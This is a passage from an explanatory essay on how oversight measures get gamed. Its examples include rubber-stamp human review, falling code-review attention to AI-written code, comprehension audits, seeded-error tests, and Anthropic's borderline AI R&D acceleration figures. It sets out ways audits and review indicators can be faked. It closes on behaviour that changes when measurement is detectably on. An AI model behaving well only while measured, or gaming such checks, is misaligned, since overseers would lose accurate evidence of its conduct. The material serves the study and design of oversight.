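Companies can also overstate AI use to investors by crediting AI with work that people did. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. According to the charges, he claimed the app automated over 90% of purchases, when the true rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors entered the orders by hand.

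Customers received what they had bought, so a count of completed orders would have looked normal. The charges concern what Saniger told investors about who had completed the orders. Securities law can apply to a false automation rate like this one, but it is much less useful against an employee who runs a pointless agent, because the company can truthfully report that AI did the work.

### A person added to satisfy the law

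Companies have the opposite incentive when the law treats full automation as the problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, come with safeguards.

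Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal human. If software refuses a loan on its own, the article applies. If the software recommends refusal and a clerk clicks "confirm" every time, the lender can argue that a person made the decision. Its official share of automated decisions could then fall from 100% to zero, even though the clerk never changed an outcome.

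European data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in February 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They asked for more than "a token gesture" from the reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have reached similar conclusions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic. In December of that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's scores and left the lending decisions to banks. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if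 the bank "draws strongly" on it.

After these rulings, a clerk who confirms everything is a poor legal defence. But courts must now decide whether the reviewer had any influence, which is hard to prove, whereas a click is easy to record. They need to know what the reviewer looked at, for how long, and how often they disagreed with the software, and the company holds those records.

### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

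Review times at an American health insurer show how little work a recorded review can involve. Many states expect a doctor to be involved before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, the software passed the claim to a doctor, who could sign off rejections in batches.

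Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. This answers some of the concern about harm, although a patient can still be left with the bill. But a doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors' signatures therefore added almost nothing if the software's matching was reliable, and would not have caught its mistakes if it wasn't. Either way, a regulator who counted rejections approved by a doctor would have recorded complete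 human oversight.

### When an oversight rule protects the system

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a useless review can be worse than letting the software decide alone. He compared 41 policies that called for human oversight of such software with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They tend to defer to the software when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

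The policies can still make faulty software acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend letting an algorithm recommend who goes to jail can point to the judge who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

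A reviewer with time, information and expertise can still catch errors, and a person who has suffered an unfair decision needs someone to appeal to. Green argues that the agency should have to demonstrate that its human review works rather than assume it. His argument implies that padding an oversight figure can also increase delegation. A regulator who sees that people approve 100% of an AI system's outputs may let a company automate more than it would with no oversight figure.

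Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the rules Green criticised. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

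Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 leaves open how much the overseer has to understand. The article also mainly covers design, so a developer can provide clear explanations and a stop button while the employer who buys the system gives staff too little time to use either. A separate article requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not set a minimum reviewing time or error-detection rate. The Act's list of high-risk uses also does not include AI R&D automation.

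### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues found the fall in review comments by studying 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are sets of code changes that an author asks colleagues to accept, and counted how many accepted pull requests another person had reviewed and how many comments human reviewers had left per thousand lines of code.

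| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person, no AI detected | about 78% | 79% |
| Reviewed by another person, AI detected | – | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | – | 1.4 |

For code with no detected AI use, the share reviewed barely changed, but comments per line fell by more than half. A regulator who tracked only the share reviewed would have seen little change in oversight. Code from accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk was reviewed less to begin with, and the share reviewed fell from roughly half to 20%.

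However, the drop in comments per line exaggerates the change in reviewers' behaviour, because pull requests got longer. The average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Multiplying its length by the comment rate gives about 1.4 comments per pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter. Some of the extra lines may have needed little attention, because the count included generated files and files copied from elsewhere.

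The data have other limits. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when it left a trace, so the "no AI detected" group probably includes some AI-generated code. Reviewers may read carefully without commenting, or discuss a change in a call. Open-source projects also differ from the private research at large AI companies, where the risks that worry Bodkin and colleagues are greatest. The figures suggest reviewers are paying less attention, but they do not measure how well anyone understood the code.

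### Asking staff to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to measure understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. The auditor would then call them at short notice to a meeting of up to about 90 minutes and ask them to explain the work. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer the questions.

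The standard applies to the team as a whole. For every important aspect, at least one person has to understand how the work fits together, what the code does and why the team made its choices. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general do not know. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team showed it had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems.

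Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built software that ranks experiments and automatically promotes the best one. Coworkers have reviewed every change to it, and the team leader describes the design well. An auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, and the leader says that the software leaves it out. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, the team discovers that the software fills in the missing results with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could win. None of the usual review statistics would have revealed this.

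Auditors would need only a modest sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance, and a company has a 36% chance of passing 20 audits in a row.

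No AI company has tried this yet, and it could be gamed in several ways. Most obviously, once the auditor calls a meeting, the team could spend the night reading code it had approved unread. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to expose this, and they want auditors to look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it. But an AI system could write convincing design notes at the time of approval, which would supply that evidence whether or not anyone had read them.

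A team could also appoint one member to learn each project well enough to pass, while the others approve whatever the agents produce. This would satisfy the rule that at least one person must be able to answer. It might even be an improvement, because one person would understand the work. But that person could end up only taking the test, with no say in the team's decisions.

The consequences of failing an audit add to the pressure. Bodkin and colleagues want audits that don't blame individuals, but a failed audit could delay a lucrative product, and everyone at the company would know whose team had failed. Managers would also have a reason to seek lenient auditors, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

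Comprehension audits have an advantage over counts of tokens or approvals because gaming them requires gaining some of the understanding they are meant to test. An employee who crams for an audit ends up knowing more about the code, though perhaps too late to prevent a mistake, whereas one who submits the same query 50 times produces nothing of value. However, Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' work and 150 hours from the company's staff.

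### Four measures of review

Audits of this kind can cover only a small sample of the work, so companies and regulators will also want figures they can collect continuously. Four obvious candidates differ in how easily companies can score well on them with reviews done only for show.

| Indicator | Easiest way to fake it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of released outputs that a person signed off | Approve everything | Outputs that nobody signed off |
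| Review time | Leave the page open | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the output |
| Rejection rate | Reject a few outputs at random | Reviewers who never object |
| Seeded-error detection: share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Plant easy errors, or tip off reviewers | Kinds of error that reviewers miss |

Suppose that AI writes 10,000 changes, of which 200 contain a serious flaw. A careful reviewer rejects 160 of the flawed changes and mistakenly rejects 40 sound ones. A careless reviewer rejects 200 changes at random, of which only four are flawed on average. In both cases, the rejection rate is 2% and a reviewer has approved 100% of the changes that the company releases. If the careless reviewer leaves each change on the screen for ten minutes, review time won't distinguish them either. But if someone plants 50 more flaws of the same kind, the careful reviewer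 will probably catch about 40 and the careless reviewer about one.

A review time of 1.2 seconds still proves that nobody read the file, though a long review time does not prove that anyone was thinking. A rejection rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on how good the AI is. If the AI improves, a diligent reviewer will reject less, so a regulator who demands a minimum rejection rate will push reviewers to turn down sound work.

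Seeded errors have a long history in airport security, where software adds images of weapons to x-rays of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. The method measures whether a person would catch a problem, which is what an oversight indicator should measure. But someone has to invent realistic errors and make sure that none reaches a finished product, and the estimates can be imprecise. With 50 planted errors, a measured detection rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

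The errors also have to be rare, or the test will overstate how many the reviewers normally catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A company that plants an error in every second change would therefore probably report a better detection rate than its reviewers achieve in ordinary work. Planting errors at a realistic rate takes longer. At one error per hundred changes, a reviewer has to check 5,000 changes to produce results for 50 planted errors.

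## Reported figures that fall on the convenient side of a line

Most official figures are estimates for which honest people can usually defend more than one value, unlike the result of a planted-error test, where the reviewer either catches the error or misses it. The choice of value matters most when a duty or reward begins at a threshold. A company whose best estimate is slightly over the line can choose another baseline, drop a doubtful data point or round down, and end up slightly under it. Shading means choosing a value that suits the reporter from those the evidence allows. When many reporters shade towards the same side of a threshold, their figures pile up there and leave a gap on the other side, a pattern economists call bunching.

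Reported figures can fall on the convenient side of a line without anyone falsifying a reading. Suppose the air in a city is exactly at a legal limit, and a slightly noisy instrument reads over the limit half the time. An official accepts any reading under the limit, but takes a second one to check whenever the first is over. Both readings will be over the limit on only a quarter of days, so the city will report 75% of days as clean. If the official took two readings every day and averaged them, the city would report 50%.

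In the earlier reporting model, every hidden point benefited the company equally. With a threshold, hiding points helps only if it moves the figure across the line. Companies already under the line have no reason to change their figures, and those far over it would have to change them a lot. So most of the distortion occurs close to the line, where it is also easiest to mistake for ordinary error.

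### Blue-sky days

In 2000 China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities, based on readings the cities supplied. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". From 2003 a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a year, among other requirements, to win a national environmental award, and the government raised the threshold to 85% in 2007. The index also counted when local officials were evaluated.

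The air on a day at 99 is practically the same as on a day at 101, and the weather does not depend on the cut-off, so unmanipulated readings should be about as common just above 100 as just below it. Suppose a city reports 60 days between 96 and 105, of which 48 are at 100 or below and only 12 are above. If each reading had an equal chance of falling on either side, a split at least this favourable to the city would occur less than once in 500,000 tries. In real data, some pollution levels are naturally more common than others, so researchers fit a smooth curve to the frequency of readings on each side of the cut-off and test whether the two curves meet there.

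Chen, Jin, Kumar and Shi (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, examined 37 large Chinese cities from 2000 to 2009 and found a sudden drop in the number of air pollution readings just above 100. The drop was larger after 2003, when a award for cities began to depend on the number of days at or below 100. Cities that won the award were also less likely to report a figure just over 100 in the last quarter of the year if they were close to their target.

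Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for the same gap in readings from 2001 to 2010 of PM10, the fine particles that most often determined the index. About half of the cities reported suspicious figures around the cut-off. They also found that the gap tended to occur on days when a false figure would have been hardest to notice.

This timing matters because a gap alone doesn't prove that anyone altered a reading. A city that expected to reach 103 could close a few factories for the afternoon and truthfully report 98. That would be a real improvement, although the same effort would have done more good on a day headed for 180. But a city making real cuts would have no reason to make them mainly on days when cheating was hard to detect. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since they had no second instrument beside each official one.

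Beijing's official count of blue-sky days rose from 100 in 1998 to 246 in 2007. In *Inconsistencies in Air Quality Metrics*, Andrews (2008) traced the reported improvement since 2002 to a shift in readings from just above the standard to just below it, and to a 2006 change in the monitoring stations used, favouring less polluted areas.

Chen, Jin and colleagues found that the index still tracked visibility and satellite measurements of particles in the air, so someone who used all the daily readings could have learned a good deal about a city's pollution. The count of blue-sky days was a much worse guide because it depended on the readings nearest the cut-off, which cities had the most reason to change.

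All of these tests needed thousands of readings. A handful of AI companies publish a few reports a year, which is far too few to show a gap around any threshold. A single reported figure of 1.97 could be accurate, or it could have been adjusted to fall below a threshold of 2. To find out, an outsider needs another measurement of the same thing, which is how economists have tested governments' reports of economic growth.

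### Economic growth seen from space

Richer places are usually brighter at night. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, found that when satellites detect 10% more light from a country, its GDP has typically grown by about 3%. Governments report their own GDP, but only the US government operates the weather satellites that recorded the light.

Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate. The study compared GDP with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using the annual ratings of political freedom by Freedom House, an American research organisation. The idea can be written as

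reported growth = β × (1 + σA) × growth in light

Here β is the usual relationship between light and GDP, and A runs from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the least free. If governments everywhere report equally honestly, σ should be zero. The calculation compares each country with its own past, so a country doesn't look suspicious just because its cities are dark.

Martínez found that less free countries reported more economic growth for the same increase in night-time light. The gap implies that the most authoritarian governments overstate annual growth by as much as 35%. If a free country reported 3% growth when light increased by 10%, the least free would report about 4% for the same increase.

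The main alternative explanation is that light and GDP are related differently under dictatorships for some reason other than manipulation, such as more heavy industry. Martínez controlled for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices, and the gap remained. But nobody can control for every difference between democracies and dictatorships, so tests of timing and motive are more persuasive.

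One of these tests used the income limit for borrowing from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends cheaply to the poorest countries. A government that wants these loans has a reason to avoid looking rich, which works against its reasons to exaggerate growth. That reason disappears once the country loses eligibility. Martínez found that the extra reported growth in authoritarian countries was larger after they had become ineligible. It was also larger before elections and in years of low growth, and it appeared only in the parts of GDP that rely on the government's own information and are hard for outsiders to check. For an innocent difference in lighting to explain these results, it would have to follow the same timing and affect the same parts of GDP.

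### How good a yardstick is light?

Night-time light has serious defects as a measure of GDP. The older satellites recorded brightness on a scale that stopped at 63, so the middle of a large city could grow richer without getting any brighter in the data. They also blurred light across several kilometres. Their sensors aged, and no satellite carried equipment to calibrate it against its replacement. Cities can switch to lamps that send less light upwards, and governments can light empty motorways.

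Light seen from space also misses much of what people produce. It hardly reflects a good harvest or accounting work done during the day. Chen and Nordhaus (2011), in *Using Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics*, concluded that light adds useful information mainly for countries with very poor statistics, and little elsewhere.

Most of these defects add noise without favouring democracies or dictatorships, so averaging over many countries and years reduces their effect. But they make the method nearly useless for judging one country in one year. If 3% more GDP corresponds to 10% more light, exaggerating GDP growth by one percentage point is equivalent to about 3% of a country's light, and a change of satellite could easily produce an error that large.

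China illustrates this difficulty. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2020), Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used nighttime light to weight other Chinese economic indicators, and their estimates of growth were often higher than the official rates. Economists who examined the country's accounts and tax records concluded that the official rates were too high.

### China's two sets of accounts

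*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) uses two sets of Chinese GDP figures, one from local governments, which calculate their own output, and one from the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing. Local governments are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets, so the Bureau corrects their data before it calculates national GDP. Since the mid-2000s, the local figures have added up to about 5% more than the national total on average.

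On the production side, all of the excess was in industrial output, and on the spending side it was in investment. Local officials had targets for investment and could influence how factories reported, while the Bureau had other sources for much of the rest.

The Bureau's correction resembles the one in the reporting model, where a regulator who knows how much companies hide can add it back. The Bureau's correction fell short when local officials changed how much they exaggerated. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, local figures became increasingly inaccurate after 2008, but the Bureau's corrections did not grow to match. Reported national growth, which had been roughly right, was then too high as well.

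To estimate the overstatement, they recalculated the output of industrial firms, wholesalers and shops from value-added tax records. These records are harder to inflate because firms that invent sales to please a mayor would owe tax on them. They also made a separate estimate from local indicators that officials had less reason to manipulate. They estimated that growth in the years after 2008 was nearly two percentage points a year below the official rate, and that investment's share of GDP in 2016 was seven percentage points below the official figure. Over six years, that gap in growth would make an economy roughly a tenth smaller than the official accounts imply.

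Tax records have weaknesses too, because collection can improve or slacken. Given the disagreement with the estimates from light, even a second measurement may not settle how large an exaggeration is. Still, Chen, Chen and colleagues could point to where the excess was in the accounts and to officials with a reason to put it there.

### A threshold of twice the pace

Anthropic has a threshold for AI R&D automation that depends on a much less certain number than GDP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives two ways to cross it. One is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has the following parts:

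- the company must "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities;
- the comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, where "extended" means at least three generations of models;
- it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, and not to more staff or computing power, so that further acceleration looks likely.

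A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computation it uses for training, and better methods make each unit three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, the company would get two ninefold improvements in a year, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The threshold matters to Anthropic because the policy ties several commitments to it. The company says it will complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test its models systematically for signs of misalignment, publishing the results with at least one independent outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic planned to finish these measures by the time its models reached the threshold, and judges that it was not close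 to finishing all of them. Crossing the threshold in August would therefore have been awkward for the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of July 15. The wording of the threshold had changed since the previous report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In private, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly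 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

"Not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" are both true descriptions of 1.97, but readers could easily take the first to mean 1.3 or 1.6, while the second would lead them to ask whether the company had begun the work it had promised.

### METR's own estimate

In November METR published its own estimate, after eleven weeks of work with data and staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 until then.

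| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's central estimate in the private August report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in that report |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same analysis under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | The same analysis with models from all developers included |
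| About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also uses the redacted evidence |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Different assumptions about difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

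Even if we take the interval at face value and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Someone who needed to deny that the threshold had been crossed could defend that position, as could someone who needed to assert it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may understate how good its earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so a comparison with their scores understates its progress.

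The choice of models also affects the figure for Anthropic alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the company put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the documentation for a later model. METR's figure of 1.9 included newer models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Without them, an observer could still argue that progress had jumped sharply once and then continued at its old pace. A company that wanted a lower figure could probably get one by leaving out unreleased models, and might give the sensible reason that their scores are confidential.

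METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its *fastest* extended progress before AI contributed much. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 1.9 / 1.2, or about 1.6. METR's 1.9 is therefore not quite the quantity in the policy, and nobody outside Anthropic can confidently convert one into the other.

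The cause of the acceleration is also open to interpretation. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. The policy only says that the doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80% surely meets that. A reader who thinks AI alone has to double the pace would put the result below the threshold, because on METR's guess AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

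### Asking the staff

When a benchmark cannot show how much AI helps, a company can ask the people who use the AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff voted in informal Slack polls by reacting with emojis. Their average answer in October was that the best internal model let them do their own work about 12 times as fast. METR regarded this as very loose evidence.

The 12 does not contradict an acceleration of 2, because the two figures measure different things. In the footnote's example, training computation still triples each year, so better methods have to supply the rest of the 81-fold improvement, or 27-fold. That equals 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of better methods in one year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic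 model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, researchers who work u times as fast improve methods √u times as fast. Combined with the footnote's example, this gives

overall pace = (1 + √u) / 2

| Speed-up of researchers (u) | Pace of better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

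Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the researchers may now need a speed-up of around 10 to double the pace, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. By this reasoning, the staff's figure of 12 is about right for a doubling. But the calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, and Cotra says much higher or lower figures are plausible.

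The table also shows how a company could mislead with a large number. In this model, doubling researchers' output makes progress only 20% faster, but the claim "AI has doubled our researchers' output" could be mistaken for crossing the threshold. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, based on the company's report that staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the estimate. Even if it is right, it would not show that the threshold had been crossed.

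People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in an experiment from February to June 2025, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 20% is out of date, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better judges. In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured benefit would be too low.

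#### A survey with a lowest answer of "under 50%"

Anthropic had relied more heavily on its staff's judgement earlier in the year. In its February risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already done so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer ruled much out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, examined how Anthropic had run the survey.

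The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they could all have ticked that box, and the company could have reported unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

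Anthropic asked the five employees who did not initially choose the lowest answer to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but the company did not contact the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question the other way. This is the same mistake an official makes by rechecking only the readings over a limit.

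The survey's wording also favoured a low answer. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers were one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of safety measures, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

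METR rated the lack of a lower option as a significant problem. It considered the wording and the follow-up minor problems, and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence other than the survey, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. The survey was therefore weak evidence for a correct conclusion. This is a problem mainly because the same survey could have supported the same conclusion about a more capable model.

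METR recommended offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees write in any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording and more participants. These changes would take very little effort and would leave the company less choice about how to present a borderline result.

### Uncertainty or gaming?

METR's criticism of the August report is fairly narrow. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) objects that the phrase "less than two" told readers too little. METR calls it "plausible" that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low and does not accuse Anthropic of inventing or falsifying data.

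Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its central estimate was below 2, and it believed the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report, the company describes a doubling as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". It was worried about something far larger, a feedback loop that could improve AI a thousandfold or more in effective terms within a year. On this view, the exact date on which progress passed 2 made little difference to safety.

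Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with much of METR's assessment and wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" faster AI was making the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this, noting that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If both sides are this uncertain even with the data, a figure on the convenient side of 2 is weak evidence of bad faith.

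An outsider can check whether a company's choices tend to lean the same way. An honest but careless company should sometimes err against its own interests. In the February survey, the missing low option, the wording, the selective follow-up and the miscounted answer all made the model look less capable. If each had been equally likely to lean either way, all four would lean low by chance only one time in 16. But this exaggerates the evidence against Anthropic, because METR was looking for weaknesses in an argument that the risk was low and would have been less concerned about flaws that made the model look more capable. The choices also weren't independent, since the same people probably designed the whole survey with the same expectation in mind.

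In August, Anthropic disclosed its doubt about its estimate in the private version but said only "not yet" in the public one. This is better evidence of shading than the estimate itself, because Anthropic knew that 2 was within reach and told the public only the less alarming part of what it knew. It is unclear whether anyone chose the phrase for that reason. People who summarise long documents routinely drop qualifications, and a writer who believed the estimate was too high may have seen nothing to hide.

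The events of November are harder to explain as avoidance. Early in the month, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR published its assessment, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

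The company could have postponed its duties for longer by citing METR's 1.4, or by pointing out that a faster baseline would reduce 1.9 to well below 2. Instead it used the part of the policy that required the least evidence. It may have done so out of caution, or on legal advice, because understating a risk to investors can be expensive.

Still, the word "expect" gives Anthropic a lot of control over the date, because the threshold doesn't say how soon an expected doubling has to arrive. A company that believes AI will eventually double the pace of research could say it met the condition years ago, or wait until the doubling is a few months away. By relying on expectation in November, Anthropic also avoided saying whether its existing models had crossed the line, and therefore whether they had done so in July. What it said in November is consistent with both METR's view that a July crossing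 was plausible and Anthropic's own statement that it had not happened.

### The more concrete the line

Anthropic could have tightened the definition by naming one index, one baseline period and one list of models in advance. A result of 1.97 would then have counted as below 2, and 2.03 as above it, with no argument about what "plausible" means. But the rule would still have depended on the quality of the index.

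Anthropic's own figures show how an index can miss the danger. Its August report described Model 2, a system the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead on the company's capabilities index, about a month's normal progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the company's best released model. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Under a threshold based on the index, Model 2 would have counted as almost no advance, although it was a considerably better AI researcher.

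The company could base the threshold on the research test instead, but it would have to replace the test once models mastered those problems, and it would choose the replacement. It could also cap something easy to count, such as the number of experiments AI runs without approval, but people would find ways to run fewer, larger experiments.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found the same difficulty in interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" for it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, one of them warned that making a line more concrete takes it further from "the abstract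 intelligence explosion risk".

A vague line such as "dramatic acceleration" has the opposite weakness. It is close to what people fear, but the company has to decide when it has been crossed. Mowshowitz expects that a company would change its line or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act as if the line had been crossed if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below it. That would be sensible if the company had good judgement, but the safeguard would then be that judgement, and the line would add little to it.

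The researchers disagreed about red lines, but almost all of them favoured transparency measures. These would let outsiders see that a figure was 1.97, though they would not settle whether 1.97 counts as 2.

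## Behaviour that changes when the measurement is on

Even if everyone agreed on the index, the baseline and the threshold, a measurement could still mislead if the company could tell when it was happening. The company could behave well for exactly that long. The instrument would be accurate, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong. If a fraction w of the time is under measurement, the error in the recorded average is

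error = (1 − w) × (unmeasured behaviour − measured behaviour)

A regulator can shrink this error by measuring more of the time, or by making it hard to tell when measurement is on.

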